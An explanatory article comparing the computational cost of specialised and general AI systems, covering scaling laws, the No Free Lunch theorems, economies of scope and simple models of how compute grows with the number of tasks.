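# Specialised and general AI systems: how computational cost grows with the range of tasks

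## Specialised and general systems, and how their costs are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many tasks they can do. A *specialist* is a system trained or adapted to do one task, or a narrow group of tasks, well, such as turning recorded speech into text. A *generalist* is a single system meant to do many different tasks. For example, a chatbot such as ChatGPT translates, summarises reports, explains chemistry and writes computer code. *Breadth* is the number and variety of tasks that a system must do to a stated standard.

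Anyone who needs a hundred tasks done can build a hundred specialised systems or one general system, and the costs may differ. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Whether a set of specialised systems would do the same work for less depends on how fast computational cost grows with the number of tasks.

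Many systems fall between specialised and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers classify such systems, describes two schemes. In 2023, Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general, and separately rated how well each performs against humans. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that this makes generality a yes-or-no property, and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. A system at the fifth level can do every cognitive task that humans can. The graded scheme is more useful for studying cost, because we can only measure how cost grows with generality if generality comes in degrees.

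### Range and size

A specialised model can still take a great deal of computation to train. European law places duties on the makers of "general-purpose" models and therefore needs a test for them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb that a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only simulates the weather, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

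One of the models that the European Commission examined when setting its threshold is a language model with only 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, whose count measures its size). Training it still took more than 10²³ FLOP because its developers used an enormous amount of text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is "not an absolute rule", and a model below it can qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

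Researchers can also vary size and range separately within one experiment. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) took existing language models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and continued their training in two ways. The general versions were trained on one pass through 58 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Portuguese web pages on all subjects. The specialised versions were trained with the same compute budget, on seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting pages. General and specialised versions of the same size also needed the same compute to run. On Brazilian bar-exam questions, the largest legal model reached a lower error than the general model of the same size, with 4.3 times less compute. That figure excludes the compute used for the original general training, on which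 both versions were built.

### Training compute, inference compute and scaling laws

A language model processes text one token at a time or many at once, and in either case most of the work is multiplication by its parameters. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters spends about 2N FLOP on every token it handles. This is *inference compute*, the cost of using the model. Training costs three times as much per token, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the factor. The forward pass through the network takes 2N. The backward pass then works out how the error depends on each layer's parameters (another 2N) and on each layer's inputs, which the layers before it need for their own correction (2N more). Over D tokens of training text, *training compute* comes to

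C ≈ 6 × N × D.

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* gives the same split and traces the formula to experiments at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind.

Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Generating a 500-token answer takes 2 × 10⁹ × 500 = 10¹² FLOP, ignoring the compute needed to read the question. After 120 million such answers, inference has used as much compute as training. Because training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and inference takes 2, inference overtakes training once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it did in training.

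Both formulas are approximations that leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length. In a large model with layers about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes more computation than the rest of the model only when texts exceed roughly 64,000 tokens. For a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

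What the compute buys is the subject of *scaling laws*, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) builds on a common form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that remains at any scale. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the training text grows, at rates set by the fitted constants A, B, α and β. With a fixed compute budget, more parameters mean fewer training tokens, so some ratio of tokens to parameters minimises the loss. The standard estimate is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that later scrutiny of the fitting method suggested a ratio closer to 25.

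Developers often deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter used for DeepMind's Chinchilla model. That ratio minimises only training compute, and a smaller model trained for longer needs less compute each time it is used. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) therefore minimises training and inference compute together for a given loss. Allowing repeated attempts at each question also favours smaller models trained for longer, because a model a tenth the size can make ten times as many attempts on the same inference budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* accounts for these repeated attempts and forecasts best ratios far above 20.

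The 600-million-parameter model from the Commission's list is an extreme example of this practice, which researchers call over-training. Its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, using about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would have trained a model of roughly 33 billion parameters, which would need 55 times as much compute per token to run. Training compute is therefore not enough to determine a model's size, let alone its range of tasks. Loss is not enough either, because it is an average over whatever text the researchers chose. A model of legal Portuguese and a model of the whole web could have the same loss, each measured on its own kind of text.

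### Why breadth is hard to measure

Measuring how cost grows with the number of tasks requires counting the tasks. The European Commission considers a precise list of the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform "not feasible", so it uses training compute instead, which it calls "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

It is hard to count the tasks an AI system performs. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, looks specialised, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design cyclic peptides. Shape prediction and these three uses could reasonably be counted as one task or four. Economists have the same problem with firms. When the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed large manufacturers in the 1970s, it used a list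 of 259 lines of business (Koh and Raval, 2025, *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*). Four of these were for glass, so a company that made windows and bottles was in two businesses, whereas a coarser list would have put it in one.

How tasks are divided matters because it can change the finding. Suppose a laboratory extends a set of 10 games to 100. If the 90 additions are variants of the original 10, the compute needed might only double, and adding tasks seems to take little extra compute. If the additions have nothing in common with the original games or with one another, compute might rise tenfold, even though the count is still 100. Related tasks should clearly weigh less than unrelated ones, but there is no agreed scale for relatedness, and counts of languages or robot skills have the same problem.

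Splitting every task more finely distorts the comparison in a subtler way. If a researcher divides each of 100 tasks into ten, the general system and its computational cost stay the same, but it is now compared with a thousand specialised systems instead of a hundred. If each of the thousand has to learn basic English before it can do its small part of the work, the general system looks efficient merely because of how the researcher divided the tasks.

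The "stated standard" in the definition of breadth also matters for the comparison. If a generalist does a hundred tasks somewhat worse than a hundred specialists, comparing only their compute is misleading, because they have not done the same job. A fair comparison holds either quality or compute fixed and compares the other.

### Two claims about the cost of breadth

The claim that breadth requires more compute has a weak and a strong form. The weak claim is that a system that does more tasks needs more compute than one that does fewer. The strong claim is that it needs more compute than separate specialists would need together for the same tasks. Arguments for the weak claim are often mistaken for arguments for the strong one. For instance, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the specialist with a system that "must spend capacity and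 compute covering additional unrelated tasks". This supports only the weak claim, because specialists for those additional tasks would also need capacity and compute.

The strong claim would be false if AI had *economies of scope*, which exist when one producer can make several products for less than separate producers would spend on making one each. An economics textbook from Macmillan measures them by subtracting the cost of making the products together from the total cost of making them separately. A positive result means economies of scope, and a negative one means diseconomies. For AI, tasks take the place of products and compute takes the place of money.

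Such savings come from shared inputs, as when one machine stamps out two products. Koh and Raval credit this result to the economists Panzar and Willig (1981). In a neural network the shared inputs are parameters, so any parameters that handle English grammar can serve both translation and summarising. The savings may still be modest. For the manufacturers in the 1970s survey, Koh and Raval estimate that halving all shared inputs would have cut revenue by only 3.4% on average.

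"Economies of scope" also has another meaning in the economics of AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find significant economies of scope in the market for foundation models, the large models that other firms adapt to their own uses. Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models* explains that this means one company can produce several models more cheaply than several companies can. This does not establish whether one model can do several tasks more cheaply than several models can.

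A simple formula puts the strong claim in testable form. Let each specialist cost c, so that K of them cost Kc, and let a generalist that does all K tasks to the same standard cost

cK^b.

The exponent b says how fast the generalist's cost grows with the number of tasks.

| Tasks (K) | K specialists | Generalist, b = 0.8 | Generalist, b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10c | 6.3c | 15.8c |
| 100 | 100c | 40c | 251c |
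| 1,000 | 1,000c | 251c | 3,981c |

The generalist's cost rises in both columns, so the weak claim, which requires only that b be above 0, is true in both. The strong claim requires b to be above 1. The generalist's cost divided by the specialists' combined cost is K^(b−1), so a small departure of b from 1 matters more as the number of tasks grows. Going from 99 tasks to 100 adds about 0.3c to the generalist's cost when b = 0.8 and about 3c when b = 1.2, while adding another specialist costs c.

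The formula assumes that each task takes the same amount of compute on its own and that b stays constant, and neither is likely to be exactly true. According to the Macmillan textbook, economies of scope may exist at one level of output and not at another. Similarly, an exponent measured on ten languages may not hold for a thousand.

### Four costs to keep apart

A system has several costs, and breadth can be cheap by one and expensive by another.

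The formula fits training from scratch best. Specialists' training bills add up, so Kc is the right figure to beat.

When a system already exists, adding a task to a set of specialists means building another specialist, while a generalist can be trained further on new text, as Malaquias Junior and colleagues did. Their largest run, with 14 billion parameters and 58.7 billion tokens, took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Such training can make the model worse at things it previously did well, and repairing that damage takes more compute.

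For each use, the generalist's compute should be compared with c instead of 100c, because a person who wants a translation runs one specialist and the other 99 use no compute. Suppose that each specialist has one billion parameters and that a generalist needs 40 billion to match all hundred. The generalist has fewer parameters than the specialists combined, but it uses 40 times as much compute per token as one specialist, unless it can leave most of its parameters unused.

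Memory falls in between. At two bytes per parameter, the hundred specialists take up 200 gigabytes and the generalist takes up 80, so a data centre that offers every task needs less memory with the generalist. A phone that only translates needs just one specialist, which takes up 2 gigabytes. Models can also need a lot of working memory for the text they are processing. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates 8 gibibytes for a single text of about 8,000 tokens in a moderately sized model with 64 layers.

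*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) lists higher inference energy, larger memory footprints and longer delays among the intrinsic drawbacks of generality. All three arise when someone runs the model, where a generalist is compared with a single specialist. The paper proposes ranking models by their performance in one domain, divided by the sum of their lifetime energy use and a weighted economic cost. Because ability outside that domain doesn't count towards the score, the ranking would suit a hospital that only needs its X-rays read but would mislead a company that needs a hundred different tasks done.

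## The argument that limited resources favour specialists

In February 2026 Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv published a detailed case for specialised AI, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want researchers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any mental task a person can, as the goal of the field. Their reasoning about resources runs roughly as follows:

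1. Every system has finite energy, computation and parameters.
2. No learning method is best on every problem, so a method does well by suiting the problem in front of it.
3. Tasks that share one system compete for its capacity.
4. Therefore a specialist beats a generalist of equal cost on the specialist's own task.

The conclusion that a generalist needs more resources to match a specialist is close to the weak claim about breadth. The argument doesn't establish how many more it needs. Some of the premises are much better supported than others.

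### Finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues infer from the finiteness of resources that a system which spreads its energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. That rules out a system that can do anything at all. But a company that wants only a hundred tasks done can multiply the budget by a hundred, which gives each task as much as a specialist would get.

Dividing the budget by the number of tasks also assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the others. Suppose that summarising contracts and answering questions about them each take ten units of compute to learn, and that eight of those ten are used to learn to read legal English. Two specialists need 20 units in total. One system that learns both tasks needs 12, because it learns to read legal English only once.

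Even when tasks have nothing in common, a developer can package a hundred specialists with a small program that picks the right one for each request, and sell the result as a single system. This system costs 100c plus the cost of the picker, so limited resources alone can't push the exponent b much above 1. That would happen only if tasks interfered with one another in a shared network and the developer had some reason not to separate them.

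### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

The premise that no learner is best on every problem rests on a theorem about search, which Wolpert and Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). A search problem here is a function f that assigns a value to every point in a finite set X, such as a cost to every possible delivery route. An algorithm looks up the value of one point at a time, never repeating a point, and can use earlier values to choose the next one.

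Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem in a compact form. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of look-ups m, any performance measure c and any score k,

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that algorithm a has obtained after m look-ups on f. δ equals 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 if they differ, so each sum counts how many of all possible functions from X to the allowed values give an algorithm the score k. The two counts are always equal.

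In a small example, a function gives each of four points, 00, 01, 10 and 11, the value 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible functions. An algorithm has two look-ups to find a 1. If it checks 00 and then 01, it fails only when both are 0. That happens in four functions, because the other two points can have any values, so the algorithm succeeds on 12. An algorithm that checks 11 and then 00 also succeeds on 12. Choosing the second point based on the first result doesn't help, because across all 16 functions the value at one point gives no information about the value at any other.

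A counterpart from 1996 covers learning from examples. Every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no classification problems, as *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains. If a learner sees the values of one of the same 16 functions at three points and has to guess the fourth, exactly two of the functions fit what it has seen, one with a 0 at the fourth point and one with a 1. Any guess is therefore right for only one of them.

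Neither theorem implies that specialists have an advantage. A narrow method, a broad method and blind guessing all perform equally well when averaged over all functions. To beat blind guessing, a method has to suit the problems it is used on, but the set of problems it suits can be large or small.

The search theorem doesn't cover computational cost. Wolpert and Macready count distinct look-ups and exclude measures such as running time from their results. Two algorithms that find an answer in ten distinct look-ups are equal by this count, even if one does a million times as much arithmetic to choose each point.

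### Whether real problems resemble the average problem

Thirty yes-or-no questions about a patient have about a billion possible sets of answers. A function that labelled each set "ill" or "healthy" by the toss of a coin could only be written down as a table with a billion entries, and nobody could predict one entry from the rest. Almost all of the functions the theorem averages over are like this.

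Goldblum and colleagues make the idea precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. For labels chosen by coin toss, that program is about as long as the labels themselves. They prove that, with very high probability, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than guessing on a large enough dataset with such labels. They then use trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, most of which shrink well below the size that random labels would need.

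They also tested whether a network built for one kind of data could learn another. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays into a small picture, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a convolutional network, a design meant for photographs, to predict the labels. The network did well even though the pixels had no meaningful arrangement, and its bias towards simple solutions accounted for most of its performance. In another test, the language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences as the formulas needed to generate them got longer.

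The theorem stops holding once the set of problems has even a little structure. According to Igel and Toussaint, it holds for a set of equally likely functions only if shuffling the values among the points always produces a function in the set. The four functions that have a single 1 meet this condition, and every algorithm needs 2.5 look-ups on average to find the 1. If the function whose 1 is at point 11 is removed, an algorithm that leaves that point until last needs 2 look-ups on average, and one that starts there needs 3. Only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of the 16 functions meet the condition.

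Real problems generally violate the condition too. For example, two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two stops usually have similar lengths. Igel and Toussaint prove that ruling out the largest possible jumps in value between neighbouring points is enough to violate the condition. They claim only that this allows for a "Free Appetizer", meaning that one algorithm can now be better than another, though not necessarily much better.

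Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers people who think that this disposes of the theorem. He never meant the average over all functions to describe the world. Showing that real problems are unevenly distributed doesn't show which algorithm to use, because performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the actual distribution. In the example with three functions, the missing function helps an algorithm that leaves 11 until last and hurts one that starts with it. He also objects that attempts to refute the theorem by appealing to short programs simply assume a distribution in which short programs are likely.

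The compression experiments offer some evidence for that assumption, since they measure real datasets. They provide less evidence about how much computation a wider range of tasks requires, because Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network on each table. One design can learn many unrelated tasks, but it is unknown whether one set of parameters could hold them all with little computation.

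Two of their other arguments for a single learner rely on methods that save human effort or data but don't reduce the computation required. They calculate that a developer could pick the best of 100 million models with 20,000 test examples, and that the chosen model's error on new data would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The developer would still need all 100 million models to be trained, and they call the procedure impractical. They also combined a small image network that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on large datasets. The combination did well on both, but using it requires running both networks.

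### Competition between tasks

When tasks share a network, they can compete for capacity or require opposing changes to the same parameters. Researchers have measured this effect in games and robots. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning tasks together can also help when the tasks share an underlying structure, so their premise is true of only some sets of tasks.

Stein's paradox, a well-known result in statistics, favours learning things together even when they are unrelated. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) discusses it, although the paper argues for specialisation. Suppose a researcher measures ten unrelated quantities once each, with random errors of the same size. The natural estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. A joint method has a lower expected total error whenever there are three or more quantities. It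 shrinks all the measurements towards a common point, by an amount that depends on all of them.

If each measurement error has a variance of 1, the ten separate estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. Shrinking them towards the common point cuts this to 2 if all the true values lie there. The reduction gets smaller as the true values lie further away, but shrinking never increases the expected total error. This guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate of any single quantity can get worse. One specialist may therefore beat the joint method on its own task even though the specialists as a group do worse.

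El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the paradox is a result about information that ignores computation, and that a general estimator may need far more resources. They are right that it ignores computation. The extra arithmetic is trivial for ten measurements, but the paradox provides no estimate of it for a large neural network.

Goldfeder and colleagues also see mixtures of experts, whose parts specialise in different inputs, as a sign that tasks don't share parameters well. They expect a system that predicts protein structures and also folds laundry to do worse on proteins than a specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization".

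That exception weakens the argument considerably, because developers train a mixture of experts as a single system, and its specialised parts can work alongside parts that every task uses. If it counts as specialised, a generalist can be specialised too, and "specialisation wins" becomes advice on how to build a generalist. Anyone choosing between one general system and a hundred specialised ones would still need to compare how much computation each option would use.

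### Worst cases in planning

A further argument concerns planning, which makes up much of what people mean by "do anything". Goldfeder and his co-authors cite a 1994 result by Tom Bylander about STRIPS, a standard way to write down planning problems. A STRIPS problem consists of facts that are true or false, such as "the door is open", and actions that require some facts and change others. The planner must find a series of actions that leads from the starting facts to a goal. Thirty facts allow about a billion situations, and every extra fact doubles the number.

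Bylander proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest examples. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a specialised agent can avoid such exponential running times because it handles fewer kinds of situation, goal and action.

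But the hardest examples may rarely come up, and people often don't need the best solution. For example, a robot that has to rearrange a hundred blocks into new towers can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, which takes at most 200 moves. Finding the shortest plan is a hard problem in general, but 200 moves might be good enough for a warehouse. Wolpert and Macready note that much of complexity theory deals with finding the optimal solution in the worst case.

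Bylander's result also concerns growth in the size of one problem, whereas the computation that breadth requires depends on the number of kinds of problem. A very narrow task, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, can be hard in the worst case even for an agent that does nothing else. According to Wolpert, thousands of person-years of research have helped, presumably by producing algorithms suited to the routes that people care about. A generalist could use the same algorithms, but it would need extra computation to recognise that it has been given a routing problem.

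Goldfeder and his co-authors conclude that broad generality "has no reason to be computationally cheap", without claiming that planning is impossible in practice. Their conclusion is fair, but the lack of a guarantee that generality needs little compute isn't evidence that it needs a lot.

### General and universal intelligence

Part of the paper continues a public dispute from December 2025. LeCun, then leaving his post as chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that human generality is an illusion. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his explanation that people seem general to themselves because they can only consider problems they can think of.

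Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Analytics Insight's *AGI debate heats up as Hassabis, LeCun clash and Musk weigh in*, Hassabis wrote that the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He added that human brains and today's large AI models come close to being Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

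In response, Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish universal intelligence from general intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. They think humans have neither, because real brains have limited memory, time and attention. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, would lose to a program that isn't particularly difficult to write, and people call him good at chess because they compare him with other people.

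This dispute has little bearing on computational cost. Hassabis sets aside limits on time and memory, which make up that cost, so a machine that took a billion years to learn chess would pass his test. (Current models may not pass it even in theory. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the usual design for language models, can only work with a finite length of text and so fall short of a Turing machine.) LeCun and his co-authors compare human abilities with the set of all possible functions. By that standard, even a machine that could do every job in the economy would look narrow, and most buyers want a system for far fewer tasks than that.

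### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that AI methods which improve with more computation have tended to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. This might seem to count against specialisation, since specialised systems have often relied on expert knowledge.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's observation but distinguish between knowing about a subject and concentrating on it. They say that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with one algorithm and no human strategy, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

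The distinction is sound, but concentrating on a subject still takes some knowledge of it. The developer has to decide which data are about proteins, for example. This kind of decision is easy for chess and much harder for biology or law. If the developer leaves out data that would have helped, human judgement has limited what the system could learn, much as Sutton warned.

### Human workers and machines

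El-Mhamdi and colleagues review long-standing criticisms of human specialisation. Factory work split into tiny tasks damaged workers' minds and bodies, and the French sociologist Georges Friedmann described it as work "in crumbs". High specialisation also leaves people bored and less motivated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that these objections don't apply to machines, because software doesn't suffer in these ways and, in their view, people have no moral duty to protect it.

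This removes some reasons against specialisation but doesn't show that specialisation saves compute. The usual reasons for human workers to specialise also apply poorly to AI systems. An accountant spends years in training that can't be copied into the next accountant, so it makes sense for each person to learn one trade. But a developer can train a model once and copy it for every user. Copying makes it cheaper to supply either a specialist or a generalist to many people.

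El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss why firms sometimes bring their suppliers in-house instead of specialising. One reason is that contracts are costly when it's hard to specify what the supplier should deliver. A group of specialised AI systems has a similar problem, because something has to divide up the job, pass partial results along and check that they fit together. Goldfeder and colleagues want engineers to design this coordination deliberately. Running it would use compute, which is left out of a comparison that counts only the compute used by the specialists.

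El-Mhamdi and colleagues also mention drawbacks of integration, including market power and security. When many services depend on one system, a single breach can expose all of its customers, and they cite the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's online email service as an example. A buyer might reasonably pay for separate systems for security, even if one general system were cheaper to run.

### One method or many skills

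Most of the argument depends on whether being good at law, chess and cookery takes three separate skills or one good method of learning and reasoning. If the skills are separate, a generalist has to learn each one without help from the others, but if one method underlies them all, learning the first skill already covers most of the computation needed for the second.

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an essay on an online forum, describes two possibilities. On the compact view, a single method, not a collection of narrower ones, works efficiently across real-world problems, so a system that gets better at prediction in one field also gets better in others. On the ensemble view, a general intelligence is many narrow problem-solvers joined together, and it has to learn each new field separately.

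The essay leans towards the ensemble view, with little confidence, mainly on evidence from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave an adult unable to recognise faces but still able to recognise objects, and a much rarer condition has the reverse effect. Practice at chess or the piano also seems to build dedicated circuits. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision can take on reading braille, which suggests a more general ability to learn. Evolution may also have missed a compact design that engineers could find, so the brain is weak evidence about what is possible for machines.

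The compression experiments don't settle the question, because Goldblum and colleagues mainly show that real datasets share simplicity, and two datasets can each be simple without having anything else in common. The case for breadth depends on how much easier one task becomes after learning another. Kolmogorov complexity can express something close to this. K(y) is the length of the shortest program that produces y, and K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when x is already available. The saving is K(y) − K(y|x), which is almost zero for unrelated data even if both K(x) and K(y) are small. A commenter on the forum essay makes a similar point by describing a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. The landscape has plenty of structure to exploit, but a climber still has to find each spike separately.

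A simple calculation shows what each view predicts. Suppose that each specialist costs c to make and that some share of this, s, goes on learning that every task needs. A generalist pays for the shared part once and for the rest K times:

sc + K(1 − s)c.

| Shared part of each specialist's cost | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10c | 100c | 1,000c |
| Half | 5.5c | 50.5c | 500.5c |
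| 90% | 1.9c | 10.9c | 100.9c |
| 99.9% | 1.01c | 1.1c | 2c |

If the skills are entirely separate, the top row applies, and the generalist needs as much compute as all the specialists together. Interference between tasks would make it need more. If a compact method covers the tasks, the result is something like the bottom row, where a generalist that does a thousand tasks needs about as much compute as two specialists. That generalist would also be hardly larger than a specialist, so running it would take little more compute.

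The commenter who described the spikes also proposes a third kind of intelligence, which has a general ability to build special-purpose skills as it needs them. The essay's author replies that this is mostly what the ensemble view describes. Improving that general ability would reduce the computation needed to learn each new skill, but it wouldn't automatically improve the skills the system already had. Learning each task would also still take some computation of its own, since much of what a chess player learns is about particular positions and is no use in Go.

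In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do and can learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect such a system to get its generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data before it specialises, so their specialists would share a large amount of initial computation. If adapting to each task takes little computation compared with acquiring that common knowledge, a hundred of these specialists would be mostly one general system with a hundred small additions.

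## What simple models predict about the growth of compute

The exponent b in the formula cK^b depends on how a network stores several tasks at once and on how often each task comes up in training. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of both, but mostly to explain scaling laws, so deriving a growth rate for breadth from these models takes some extra arithmetic.

### Unrelated tasks in a dense network

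The simplest case needs only the 6ND rule for training compute. Suppose that K tasks have nothing in common and come up equally often, and that learning any one of them takes N₀ parameters and D₀ tokens of text. A specialist costs 6N₀D₀ to train, so K specialists cost

K × 6N₀D₀.

A generalist needs room for every task, which takes KN₀ parameters, and examples of every task, which takes KD₀ tokens. In a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every input, each of those tokens passes through each of those parameters. The cost is therefore

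6 × KN₀ × KD₀ = K² × 6N₀D₀,

and b is 2.

If ten tasks each need 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, training one specialist takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and training all ten takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The generalist has 1 billion parameters and trains on 20 billion tokens, so it needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, ten times as much as all the specialists together. In both training and use, nine-tenths of its arithmetic on any token involves parameters that only the other nine tasks need. It takes up no more memory than the ten specialists, because both options have 1 billion parameters in total.

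This estimate is calculated from the 6ND rule, not measured, and its assumptions can easily fail. The most obvious assumption is that the tasks share no parameters or data. Sharing reduces both, and each reduction lowers the compute needed. If a fraction s of each task's parameters and data serves all the tasks, the generalist needs (s + K(1 − s))² times the compute c of one specialist.

| Tasks (K) | K specialists | Generalist, nothing shared | Generalist, half shared | Generalist, 90% shared | Share needed to break even |
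|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10c | 100c | 30c | 3.6c | 76% |
| 100 | 100c | 10,000c | 2,550c | 119c | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,000c | 1,000,000c | 250,500c | 10,181c | 97% |

The break-even share is √K/(√K + 1), which rises with the number of tasks, K. Ten tasks that share half their compute require 30c in a dense network, instead of the 5.5c calculated earlier, because the network needs more compute than a specialist to learn the unshared half. Every token passes through all the parameters, so the network processes legal text with the parameters that store chess.

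A generalist built as a mixture of experts can avoid this K² growth in training compute. If it has a separate block of N₀ parameters for each task and sends each token only to the right block, training takes K × 6N₀D₀ operations, plus a small number for the selector. That brings b back to about 1, as with the package of specialists described earlier.

The calculation also assumes that a large network needs as many examples of each task as a small one. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) describes larger models as much more efficient with examples. If the generalist with ten tasks needed only half as many examples of each, it would need 50c of compute. To match the specialists' compute, it would have to learn each task from a tenth as many examples.

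### Ever rarer skills

In practice some skills come up far more often than others. Almost every English sentence requires some knowledge of word order, and very few require the boiling point of gallium. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, modelled how a network learns such a mixture. They made three assumptions:

1. What a network has to learn divides into separate pieces, such as a fact or a small algorithm, and at any moment the network either has a piece or doesn't.
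2. Some pieces reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies of the pieces follow a power law, so the k-th most common comes up with a probability proportional to k^−(1+a), where a is some positive number.

With a = 0.5, for example, the hundredth skill comes up a thousand times less often than the first.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with n skills needs parameters in proportion to n. Training time depends on the rarest of the n, because the network practises all its skills during the same run. If a network has to meet a skill a fixed number of times before learning it, the n-th skill requires a run proportional to one divided by its frequency, which is n^(1+a). Compute is the number of parameters multiplied by the training time:

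n × n^(1+a) = n^(2+a).

For a = 0.5, doubling the number of skills takes twice the parameters and 2.8 times the training time, which multiplies compute by about 5.7.

Michaud and colleagues derived the growth in parameters and in training time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by defining compute as parameters times training steps, and works out how to divide a fixed compute budget C between them. The best choice is to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill that the network has room for. The number of parameters then grows as C^(1/(2+a)), or equivalently, C grows as the number of parameters to the power 2+a.

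The part of the loss that training can still remove comes from skills the network hasn't learned. Their combined frequency falls as n^−a, so a larger a makes new skills require more compute but also makes each doubling reduce the loss more.

| a | Training time when skills double | Compute when skills double | Fall in removable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | × 2.1 | × 4.2 | 6% |
| 0.4 | × 2.6 | × 5.3 | 24% |
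| 0.5 | × 2.8 | × 5.7 | 29% |
| 1 | × 4 | × 8 | 50% |

The exponent is above 2 only because the skills appear in the training data at their natural frequencies. If a developer balanced the data so that each of the n skills made up 1/n of the examples, training time would grow as n and compute as n², the same as for unrelated tasks in a dense network.

To balance the data, the developer would need a list of the skills in it, and no such list exists for language. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a substitute on GPT-2, a small language model. They reasoned that a network has higher losses on skills that are rare in its training data, so they gave extra weight to the tokens it predicted worst. This helped most when limited to the first 2,000 of 10,000 training steps. Continuing for longer reduced the benefit and could slow training. They suspect that some tokens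 are hard to predict because they are noise, in which case the extra weight trains the network on something it can't learn.

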